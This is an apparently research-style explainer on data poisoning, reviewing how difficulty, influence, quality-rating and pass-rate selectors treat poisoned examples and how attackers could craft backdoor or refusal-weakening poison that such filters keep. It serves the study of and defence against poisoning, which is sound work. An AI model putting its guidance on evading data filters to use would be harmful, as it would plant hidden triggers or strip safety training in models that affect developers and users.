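# Data poisoning designed to survive difficulty-based and influence-based filters

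## What is data poisoning, and why does filtering matter to it?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters examples already in it, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The added or altered examples are called poison. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked.

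Poisoned data has no effect unless a model trains on it, and developers of language models rarely train on everything they collect. They score and rank candidate examples, then discard some, often most. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier researchers usually skipped this step and assumed that the poison went straight into training.

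### Where outsiders' data enters

Language models go through several stages of training on different data, as *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes. First, pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, mostly from the web. In supervised instruction tuning, developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. Preference learning follows, using people's judgements of which responses are better. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

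Anyone can publish text or images on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) showed that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The attack is possible because web content can change after a dataset's compilers check it and before a developer downloads it. The paper also describes attacks on datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, where a malicious edit only has to last until the snapshot.

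The later stages of training are harder for an attacker to reach, which *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats as a reason to worry more about web text than about instruction or preference data. But outsiders still supply much of the data for those stages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations commonly collect instructions through crowdsourcing and open-source communities, and that they find these instructions difficult to vet. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers a contractor or data vendor who controls only a small part of the tuning set.

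Shared datasets carry users' text into many models at once. The tuning mix for Olmo 3, an open language model, contains 302,406 examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the mix, reports 2.1 million examples in the whole supervised set. WildChat also accounts for 30,248 of about 150,000 preference pairs. *WildReward* (2026) uses signs of satisfaction or rejection in WildChat users' follow-up messages to train a model that scores responses.

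He and colleagues doubt that attackers can exploit much of this. Large developers keep their post-training data private, supervise its annotation and clean it, and later training can dilute poison from an earlier stage. This is a good objection to studies that assume the attacker can write to a laboratory's own data, but it is weaker for public datasets and weaker still for feedback buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. Hundreds of these interactions in the training data could plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a 7-billion-parameter model without noticeably lowering its general test scores. Because the logs were simulated, the result does not show that such votes would get through a commercial provider's feedback pipeline.

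### Backdoors, labels and lost refusals

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be an odd word, a topic or a style of writing. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A good backdoor doesn't change the model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss it.

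Dirty-label poison has a wrong label or response attached, like the relabelled images of 2017. Clean-label poison, as defined by Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, consists of altered examples that a human labeller would judge to be correctly labelled. NIST uses the term slightly differently, for attacks in which the attacker has no control over the labels. The equivalent in a preference pair is a choice of preferred response that a careful annotator would accept. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that most backdoor attacks change both the input and the label, which gives a checker two changes to notice.

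Some poison works without a trigger. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and further fine-tuning can erode that behaviour for every user. A small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers is enough to do this, and in some cases ordinary instruction data with nothing objectionable in it has the same effect. The ordinary data matters more for filtering because a search for harmful content would miss it. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the moderation model LlamaGuard on 100 openly harmful training examples, and it flagged 87. It flagged none in two sets of 100 harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers' methods had selected as likely to weaken refusals.

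### Filters that discard and selectors that keep

Developers cut down their data because training costs money and a smaller dataset can produce a better model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compared basic checks, broad filtering and strict filtering on the same instruction-tuning pool. Strict filtering left about 1.15 million examples, while broad filtering left 1.83 million. Training on the smaller set gave a higher mean score over six benchmarks (68.83 against 67.98) but a lower mathematics score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a selected 10% of a dataset matched or beat training on all of it.

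*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training should focus on hard examples because a large model can already do the easy ones. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised a coding agent's success rate from 54.2% to 57.8% by dropping programming problems that a model always solved or always failed.

Hard examples are not always the better choice, though. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty on two language models and three question-answering datasets in *Rethinking Data Selection*, and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often best. They attribute this to coverage, since the hardest examples cluster in a few regions of the data while a random sample represents all of it. A developer worried about poison may therefore lose less by giving up difficulty ranking than its popularity suggests.

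Filtering covers two different operations. One is finding bad examples and removing them. The pipeline in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rules to delete endless repetition, harmful content and personal information, then uses models to catch unnatural mixing of languages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dropping WildChat items tagged as unsafe and data with unsuitable licences or doubtful origins. Each round of its filtering removed no more than about 1% of most sets of reasoning examples. Defences against poisoning work the same way. NIST explains that they rely on poison usually looking different from regular data. One early method excluded any example that lowered the model's accuracy when added.

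The other operation selects valuable examples to keep. A selector, which is a rule or model that scores examples, ranks the whole pool, and the developer trains on the top of the ranking. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) lists loss, uncertainty, learning progress and influence among the scores in use. A difficulty score measures how uncertain or wrong a model is on an example, and an influence score estimates how much training on the example would change the model. Most of this work is on instruction data, but *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) applies the idea to preference pairs.

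A discarding filter keeps every example that isn't marked as bad, while a selector keeps only those that outscore other examples. To get past a selector, an attacker therefore has to make poisoned examples look valuable rather than just ordinary. If this works, the selector also removes clean data that would have diluted the poison.

An attacker can exploit developers' demand for useful data even before anyone ranks that data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that also raise benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. Scores rose in all 30 configurations tested, and the backdoors succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. The poison itself may not have caused the gains, because at least 90% of each source pool was clean and, on at least two of the three tasks, the comparison was with the model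 before any fine-tuning. This hardly matters to the attacker, since the developer adopts the whole dataset.

### Retention and effect

To succeed against a selector, an attacker needs poison that the selector keeps and that still changes the model in the intended way. Meeting just one of these conditions is fairly easy. Bland, well-written text will rank well on many quality measures but do no harm, and crude poison does great harm if nobody removes it.

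Li, Chen and colleagues show how crude poisoning fails. They mixed 100 openly harmful examples with 1,900 clean ones, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the mixture, and had another model rate its answers to dangerous requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating was 4.42 without filtering. When a quality filter removed the 30% of the data it ranked lowest, only 6 of the 100 harmful examples remained and the average fell to 2.50, close to the 2.28 that clean data gave at the same setting. The features that made the poison potent also made it rank low. Rewriting poison to rank higher can make it less potent. In the same study, a model trained only on poison made without a quality requirement scored 4.30, while one trained only on poison made with that requirement scored 3.58.

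How much the two requirements conflict depends on how the selector scores examples. Dirty-label poison contradicts what a model has already learned, so the model does badly on it and a difficulty score may rank it high, but a check for correct answers would remove it. Clean-label poison passes that check but may then be too easy to rank high. With an uncertainty-based selector, the requirements can coincide. Hillel and colleagues found that their attack needed cases where the model was uncertain between the true answer and the false one, because a model already confident in its answer learns little from a vote. The selector favors cases of that kind. An influence score comes closer to measuring effect directly, but it usually estimates the effect on tests the developer chose, and the attacker has other aims.

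### Measuring what a selector does to poison

The poison retention rate is the share of poisoned examples that the selector keeps. This rate can mislead on its own because the selector also discards clean data. Enrichment corrects for this by dividing the poison retention rate by the share of all examples kept. This ratio equals the poison's share of the data after selection divided by its share before.

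Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate examples are poison and the selector keeps 100, a filtering rate of 90%. If 40 of those 100 are poison, the retention rate is 80%. The poison's share has gone from 5% to 40%, an enrichment of 8. Other outcomes from the same pool look like this:

| Poisoned examples kept (of 50) | Poison retention rate | Poison share of the 100 kept | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
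| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 40 | 80% | 40% | 8 |

Random selection would give an enrichment of 1 on average. In the third row, the selector removed four-fifths of the poison but still doubled its concentration in the remaining data. Li, Chen and colleagues observed this effect with a selector called Superfiltering, which on one dataset removed harmless examples faster than harmful ones. By contrast, the quality selector described above kept 70% of all data but only 6% of their openly harmful examples, an enrichment of about 0.09.

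Enrichment describes the concentration of poisoned examples, not their number. In the worked example, the number of poisoned examples falls from 50 to 40 while their share rises eightfold. Which of the two determines the damage is a separate question.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about it, and gray-box attacks fall in between. In data selection, a white-box attacker has the exact selector and model used, and so can score each poisoned example before submitting it. An attacker with only a similar model can score examples on that model and hope the real selector ranks them similarly. An attacker who knows nothing has to guess what kinds of examples selectors tend to keep.

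An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence or selector it has to pass. Researchers assume attackers have this knowledge so that they can test the worst case, which is a much stronger test of a selector than whether it removes poison from earlier attacks. Experience with other defences suggests they are right to assume this. NIST cites a team that broke 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by designing attacks for them.

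An attacker could plausibly have full knowledge of an open model's filters. The Olmo 3 developers published the code for several of theirs, whereas most large companies disclose little about their data. Even an attacker who knows the exact scoring rule faces some uncertainty, because when a selector keeps the top 10% of examples, the cut-off depends on how everyone else's examples score.

An attacker may need only partial knowledge of a filter to get poison past it. Li, Chen and colleagues tuned poison against one quality selector, DataMan, and tested it on two others, QuRater and DEITA. Both kept substantially more of it than of the comparison poisons, even at a filtering rate of 90%. All three selectors rate quality in some form, so the result is weak evidence about selectors that rank by uncertainty or influence.

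## How do difficulty and influence filters score an example?

How a selector scores examples determines what kind of poison it keeps. The simplest scores apply to classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes.

### Uncertainty and error in image classifiers

An image classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Three common scores use these numbers to measure how uncertain the classifier is. Least confidence is 1 minus the highest probability. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy takes in all the classes:

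H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In practice the three scores rank examples almost identically. *Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) found rank correlations above 0.96 between confidence and the other two scores on the CIFAR image datasets.

None of the three uses the example's label. This suits active learning, in which a model picks the unlabelled images that people should label next. When the data already has labels, a selector can measure error as well as uncertainty. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed the error L2-norm, or EL2N:

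EL2N = E‖p − y‖

In this formula, p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and E is an average over several training runs. The table gives the scores for three images from a single run.

| Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Label | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | cat | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
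| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | cat | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 1.31 |

For the second image, entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94, and EL2N is √(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.65. The first and third images differ only in their labels, so their uncertainty scores are the same, but EL2N is far higher for the one labelled "dog". Dirty-label poison can therefore rise to the top of an EL2N ranking, at least until the classifier has learned the wrong label.

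Forgetting counts share this weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a classifier got an image wrong after getting it right earlier in training. They treated images the classifier never learned as forgotten infinitely often. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the images were never forgotten in any of five runs, and developers can leave many of these out of training with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the classifier forgot the relabeled images most.

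Paul and colleagues found that training on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores slightly improved accuracy, and that leaving out a small group with the very highest scores improved it further, especially when some labels were wrong. A developer who removes the highest-scoring examples this way would probably also remove the crudest dirty-label poison.

These scores change during training. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, reduce the resulting noise by calculating entropy after every epoch (one pass through the training data), rescaling each epoch's values to between 0 and 1, and averaging them across epochs. They aim to keep poison out, whereas most earlier scores were used only to save training time.

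A selector can score examples with a different model from the one the developer will eventually train. On CIFAR-10, Coleman and colleagues chose which examples to discard using small models that trained more than ten times faster than the larger model. They could discard up to half the data without reducing the larger model's accuracy. EL2N scores also carry over between network designs. Attackers can therefore estimate an example's score without access to the developer's model.

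### Difficulty in instruction data

Class-based scores don't transfer easily to chat data, where a response is a long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and many different responses can be good. EL2N and forgetting counts also depend on full or repeated training runs, which are expensive for large models. Researchers working on instruction data turned instead to the probability that a model gives to the response in the dataset. The usual measure is perplexity:

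PPL(y|x) = exp(−(1/N) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁))

Here x is the instruction and y is the response, which has N tokens. The expression inside the brackets is the average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on the examples with the highest perplexity gave worse results than training on random ones. They used various scores to choose 6,000 examples for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, then had GPT-4 mark the trained model's answers out of 10. With examples from a pool of fairly good data, the mark was 4.06 for high perplexity and 5.84 for random selection. With a poorer pool, the marks were 1.89 and 4.93. The high-perplexity examples typically had very short responses.

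The instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD, allows for the fact that some responses are hard to predict whatever the instruction. It compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

IFD = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

A low score means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A score just under 1 means that the instruction barely helps, so the example counts as difficult. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score as a ratio of average losses. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the selector mentioned earlier, introduced the version with perplexities.

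Suppose a response has an average loss of 2.0 per token without its instruction. If the instruction lowers the loss to 1.2, the first version of IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60 and the second is exp(1.2 − 2.0) = 0.45. If it lowers the loss only to 1.9, the scores are 0.95 and 0.90. If it raises the loss to 2.2, the scores are 1.10 and 1.22. Both methods drop examples that score above 1, because the instruction and response probably don't belong together, and keep the highest-scoring examples below 1. To be kept, poison therefore has to score high but below 1. A response unrelated to its instruction may score above 1, while an obvious answer to a simple request scores too low.

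How well IFD works depends on the data. In *From Quantity to Quality*, a model trained on about 5% of the Alpaca instruction dataset beat one trained on all of it. Liu and colleagues found that IFD did about as well as random selection on their better pool (5.91 against 5.84) but much worse on the other pool (2.46 against 4.93).

Superfiltering calculates IFD with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that anyone can download. An attacker who knows that a developer uses this method can compute the exact score of every poisoned example, though not the cut-off. Predicting how a different model would rank the data is harder. Across three datasets, GPT-2's IFD rankings correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the two models' top 5% shared only 24% to 42% of their examples. That overlap is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it leaves an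 attacker with considerable uncertainty about which examples will be selected when the filter keeps only a small fraction of the data.

### Gradients and influence functions

Other scores estimate how training on an example would affect the model. They start from the example's gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite the gradient to reduce the loss.

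The simplest score of this kind, GraNd, is the length of the gradient of an example's loss, averaged over several training runs: E‖∇ℓ(z)‖, where ℓ(z) is the loss on example z. Paul and colleagues proved that removing an example from a training step changes the rate of improvement on any other example by at most a constant times this length. This is only an upper bound, so an example with a high score can still have a small effect, because different examples' gradients can cancel out.

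In a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient that GraNd uses is a sum of one gradient per class, each weighted by pₖ − yₖ, the error that EL2N measures. EL2N therefore approximates GraNd, up to a constant, when the per-class gradients have similar lengths and are roughly orthogonal. An early version of the paper reported that GraNd also worked on untrained networks, but that result came from a software bug and was withdrawn.

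An influence function estimates an example's effect on one particular test example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average training loss R, and give one training example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

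When ε is small, ∇R(θ) is approximately H(θ − θ̂). H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around its minimum. Solving for the change in the weights gives

θ − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example z′, and dividing by ε, gives the influence score:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative score means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on the test example. The Hessian term reflects how strongly the other training data limits the resulting change in the model's parameters.

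The derivation assumes that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption normally holds for a neural network. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so a large model's Hessian is too big to compute exactly.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following training one step at a time. If a step of size η uses example z, the weights change by −η∇ℓ(z). To a first approximation, the loss on z′ then falls by η∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z), the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Their score, TracIn, adds this up over checkpoints, which are copies of the weights wᵢ saved during training:

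TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z)

The sign is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, so a positive score means z helps. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated change per step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

Comparing an example with itself gives its self-influence, Σᵢ ηᵢ‖∇ℓ(wᵢ, z)‖², which depends on the length of its gradient and on no other example. Pruthi and colleagues used it to look for wrong labels. After they mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10, the top 20% of images by self-influence included more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. A developer could use the same ranking to remove suspicious examples, and an attacker could use it to get a selector to keep them.

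Influence estimates are less reliable for language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful data. When this data made up 8% of the set, three influence methods identified it in at most 7.3% of cases on Llama 2, while comparing the model's internal representations succeeded in 97.7%. They attribute the poor results to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, most fundamentally, the fact that a change in weights may not produce a matching change in behaviour. Tracing an answer to its source is a different task from choosing useful training data, so the result doesn't rule out using influence scores for selection.

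### How LESS selects instruction data

LESS, from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapts TracIn to instruction tuning. The developer supplies a few validation examples of the skill the model should gain, and the method looks for training data whose gradients point the same way. It works in five steps:

1. The developer briefly trains a selection model on a random 5% of the candidate data, for four epochs, and saves a checkpoint after each. This training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the resulting gradients are less than 2% of the size of the model.
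2. At each checkpoint, the method calculates the update that every candidate example would cause. It follows the rule of Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use for instruction tuning, which adjusts each weight's step using past gradients.
3. Multiplying each update by a random matrix of 1s and −1s shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between vectors, so the method can compare the short versions.
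4. The method shrinks the validation gradients in the same way and averages them within each subtask, such as a language or a type of reasoning problem. It then scores every candidate against every subtask.
5. Each candidate keeps its highest score on any subtask. The developer trains on the top 5%, with either the same model or a different one.

The score in the fourth step is

Inf(z, V) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ(V), Γᵢ(z))

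where V is a validation subtask, gᵢ(V) is its average gradient at checkpoint i, Γᵢ(z) is the candidate's Adam update and ηᵢ is the learning rate. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Xia and colleagues first tried the plain dot product. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, because the loss is averaged over tokens, so the dot product favoured them and the trained models did markedly worse. Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size. With it, training on the selected 5% of about 270,000 examples often gave better results than training on the full set.

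The validation sets were small, and one had nine examples, each in a different language. Because a candidate only has to match one subtask, a single validation example can determine which data the filter selects.

### Gradient size and gradient direction

These scores differ in whether they depend on the size of an example's gradient, its direction, or both. GraNd and self-influence measure size, and EL2N approximates it. None of these three compares the gradient with a target, so a large gradient in any direction raises an example's score. LESS ignores size and measures how closely the gradient's direction matches that of a target the developer trusts. TracIn uses the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies their lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. As *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes, outliers with unusually large gradients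 can therefore seem more influential than they are.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose the trusted target is the vector (1, 0):

| Candidate's gradient | Size | Dot product with target | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure ranks a different candidate highest. The first candidate has the highest dot product, the second has the highest cosine, and the third has the largest size, even though it has no effect on the target.

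To get a good size score, poison only has to change the model strongly, and that change can be the one the attacker wants. A good direction score also requires the poison to push the model towards the developer's target. This is harder, but the poison can still serve the attacker's aim as well. In the table, the gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, but its component at right angles to the target is 80% of its length. A real model has millions of directions at right angles to the target that an attacker could use. A direction score also depends on the validation examples, so it stops being useful if the attacker can change them.

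An attacker can use the same calculation with a different target. Li, Chen and colleagues built poison to pass quality filters and estimated its effect as the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of openly harmful examples.

Entropy, perplexity and IFD don't use gradients. They also don't compare examples with a trusted target, so an attacker can satisfy them with data that doesn't help the developer's chosen task. The implicit reward gap used to rank preference pairs is closer to a measure of gradient size, because pairs with a smaller gap get a larger weight in the training update, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* shows.

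### Quality ratings from another model

Quality selectors ask a language model to judge the text. In Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts on writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and the expertise needed to understand them. The researchers assumed that the probability of preferring text B to text A depends on the difference between two hidden ratings:

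P(B preferred to A) = σ(s_B − s_A)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so equal ratings give 50%. QuRater, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 250,000 comparisons for each criterion to rate single texts. Texts are then drawn at random, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is a text's rating and τ controls the randomness. Setting τ close to 0 selects the highest-rated texts, but a value of 2 gave more consistent results across tasks. With this randomness, a high rating makes a poisoned text more likely to be selected but doesn't guarantee it.

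DataMan (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates each text from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and an overall score. The researchers found the criteria by having GPT-4 explain why some documents had extremely high or low perplexity, but the ratings correlate only weakly with perplexity.

DEITA comes closer to measuring difficulty. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite instructions to be increasingly complex, then rank the versions of each. They trained one model to predict these complexity ratings and another, in a similar way, to rate response quality. DEITA goes through the highest-scoring examples first and skips any too similar to those already chosen, which would limit an attacker who submitted many near-copies. Selecting on complexity alone scored 6.27 and 5.57 on the two pools where perplexity and IFD had done badly or unevenly.

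Expertise and complexity ratings describe how hard a text would be for a reader, while entropy and IFD depend on how hard it is for a particular model to predict, so the two can disagree. Quality filters based on perplexity reverse the preference for hard text and keep text that is easy for a model to predict. Wettig and colleagues warn that this lets in simple, repetitive material. None of these ratings estimates what training on a text would do to the model, so harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals can score well.

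### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times and an automatic checker marks the answers. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate. *ReNCE* (2026) gives a general form of the filter, which keeps a prompt x only if

t_hard < ρ(x) ≤ t_easy

where ρ(x) is the pass rate and the two thresholds exclude problems that are too hard or too easy. Common training methods compare each attempt with the average for its group. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that the signal is strongest at a pass rate of 50%. With eight independent attempts at that rate, the chance that all eight get the same mark is under 1%. At a pass rate of 90% it is 43%.

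Developers set the difficulty limits differently. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes removing mathematics problems with pass rates of 0% or 100% after each epoch, then giving the hard ones a 10% chance of returning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) had a weak model and a strong model each attempt every problem 16 times. It dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times. It also dropped problems that the strong model never solved, because their reference answers might be wrong.

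*QUBRIC* (2026), which trains on answers scored against written criteria, kept prompts with pass rates of 20% to 50%. Its model scored 71.2 on a set of hard prompts, compared with 69.9 and 70.3 for two other ranges, and removing the filter lowered the score by 6.8 points. Because several overlapping ranges work, an attacker who aims for a moderate pass rate may not need to know a developer's exact limits.

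Like a size score, a pass-rate filter favours prompts with a strong training signal, whatever that signal teaches. It also relies on the checker, and *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) warns that when a model solves nearly everything, small errors in the checker can dominate what it learns. The developers filtered their prompts again between training stages, using the current model to remove those that had become too easy. This might remove a poisoned prompt, but only after the model had learned the behaviour it rewards.

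*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisoned this kind of training by changing only the prompts. About 200 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor that weakened refusals, regardless of dataset size, and ordinary training performance hardly changed. That figure counts examples used in training, so it doesn't show what share of poisoned examples would survive a filter. To pass a filter, each prompt would also have to be one where the model earns a reward on some attempts and misses it on others.

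### Which scores developers use

Pass-rate filtering is the best documented of these methods in 2025 and 2026, and it appears in developers' own technical reports. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes it as routine to discard tasks that a model always or never solves. Quality ratings are also well established. Li, Chen and colleagues cite many public training pipelines that combine quality selection with content moderation, and *Edu-QuRating* (2026) extends QuRating's pairwise method with newer models.

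Evidence for the others comes mostly from research. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses LESS as one of three ways to represent examples when comparing selection methods, and Li, Chen and colleagues included Superfiltering among the selectors they tested. For language models, response-based difficulty, quality ratings and pass rates have largely replaced the older classifier scores. Image researchers still use the older scores. In 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger compared entropy, margin, least confidence, forgetting counts, GraNd and EL2N on poisoned image data.

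## Do these filters remove poison that was not designed for them?

Whether a filter removes poison that was not designed to survive filtering depends on what the filter's score measures and on whether the model that calculates the score has trained on the poison.

### Why models learn ordinary backdoors early

An attacker who poisons 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images puts the same trigger on 2,500 images and gives them all the same label. To recognise a cat, a classifier has to combine many features that vary from photograph to photograph, but the trigger alone predicts the label of every poisoned image. The poisoned images therefore push the model's weights in much the same direction. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found that the gradients of poisoned images were much more similar to one another than those of clean images, especially in the first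 epochs. As these updates add up, the model becomes confident about the poisoned images, and their loss and entropy fall.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. In every case the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

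A selector that keeps hard examples will tend to drop poison like this, even though it does not test for poison. Images with a trigger are mislabelled in a consistent way, so once the classifier has learned the rule, its error on them is small. The earlier finding that wrongly labelled images get high EL2N scores and forgetting counts applies to randomly mislabelled images, which have no pattern in common and have to be memorised one by one.

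*BackdoorBench* found some exceptions with BadNets, the small-patch attack of 2017, in which the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the backdoor still worked well in the end. Zhao and Wressnegger found that using less poison also slows the learning of the backdoor and narrows the early gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. The gap also closes late in training, when the model has learned most of the clean images. Their earlier paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), found that some clean images end up with a loss as low as that of the poisoned ones, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups exactly.

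### Standard selection scores on poisoned images

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested the standard scores. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with Blend, an attack that lays a faint picture (here, Hello Kitty) over an image and changes its label. They used each score to select subsets of several sizes, trained a classifier on each subset, and repeated every test five times. Without selection, the attack succeeds on at least 95% of triggered images.

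| Selection score | Result against 5% Blend poison |
|---|---|
| Entropy, margin, least confidence | Poison share below 5%, but large differences between runs |
| Forgetting counts, GraNd | Smaller differences between runs, but no reliable protection |
| EL2N | Attack success of 2–6%, with some poison still in the subset |
| k-Center Greedy, Glister, DeepFool | Unstable selection, high attack success or lower accuracy |

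The three uncertainty scores had an enrichment below 1, as the early-learning explanation predicts. This is less useful than it sounds because the scores come from a single point in training, and the selected subset could be nearly free of poison in one run and contain a lot of it in another. The problem grew worse towards the end of training, when the classifier had become confident about clean images as well. A developer who selects data once cannot tell which kind of run it was.

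Adding up entropy or margin over many epochs brought the poison share close to zero, and Zhao and Wressnegger built a defence on this result. Adding up least confidence in the same way left a high share of poison, even though all three scores rank ordinary CIFAR images almost identically.

EL2N did best against Blend but failed against WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a picture to it. Classifiers learn the WaNet backdoor more slowly, so its poison looks hard to classify for longer. GraNd may have a different weakness because it ranks images by gradient size, and *BackdoorBench* measured much larger gradients on poisoned images than on clean ones early in training. Calculating GraNd early could therefore favour the poison.

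k-Center Greedy failed for another reason. It ignores difficulty and repeatedly picks the image that differs most from those already chosen, so that the subset covers the whole dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger point out that full coverage makes it more likely that poison gets in. If triggered images form a group of their own, a method that tries to represent every group will include some of them. This is awkward for developers, since coverage is also what made random selection competitive with difficulty ranking in the experiments by Pandia and colleagues.

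The test also somewhat favored the filters. Zhao and Wressnegger skipped the usual step of balancing the subset across classes, because balancing would have made the filters more likely to select poison from the attacker's target class.

### Poison that looks hard to a language model

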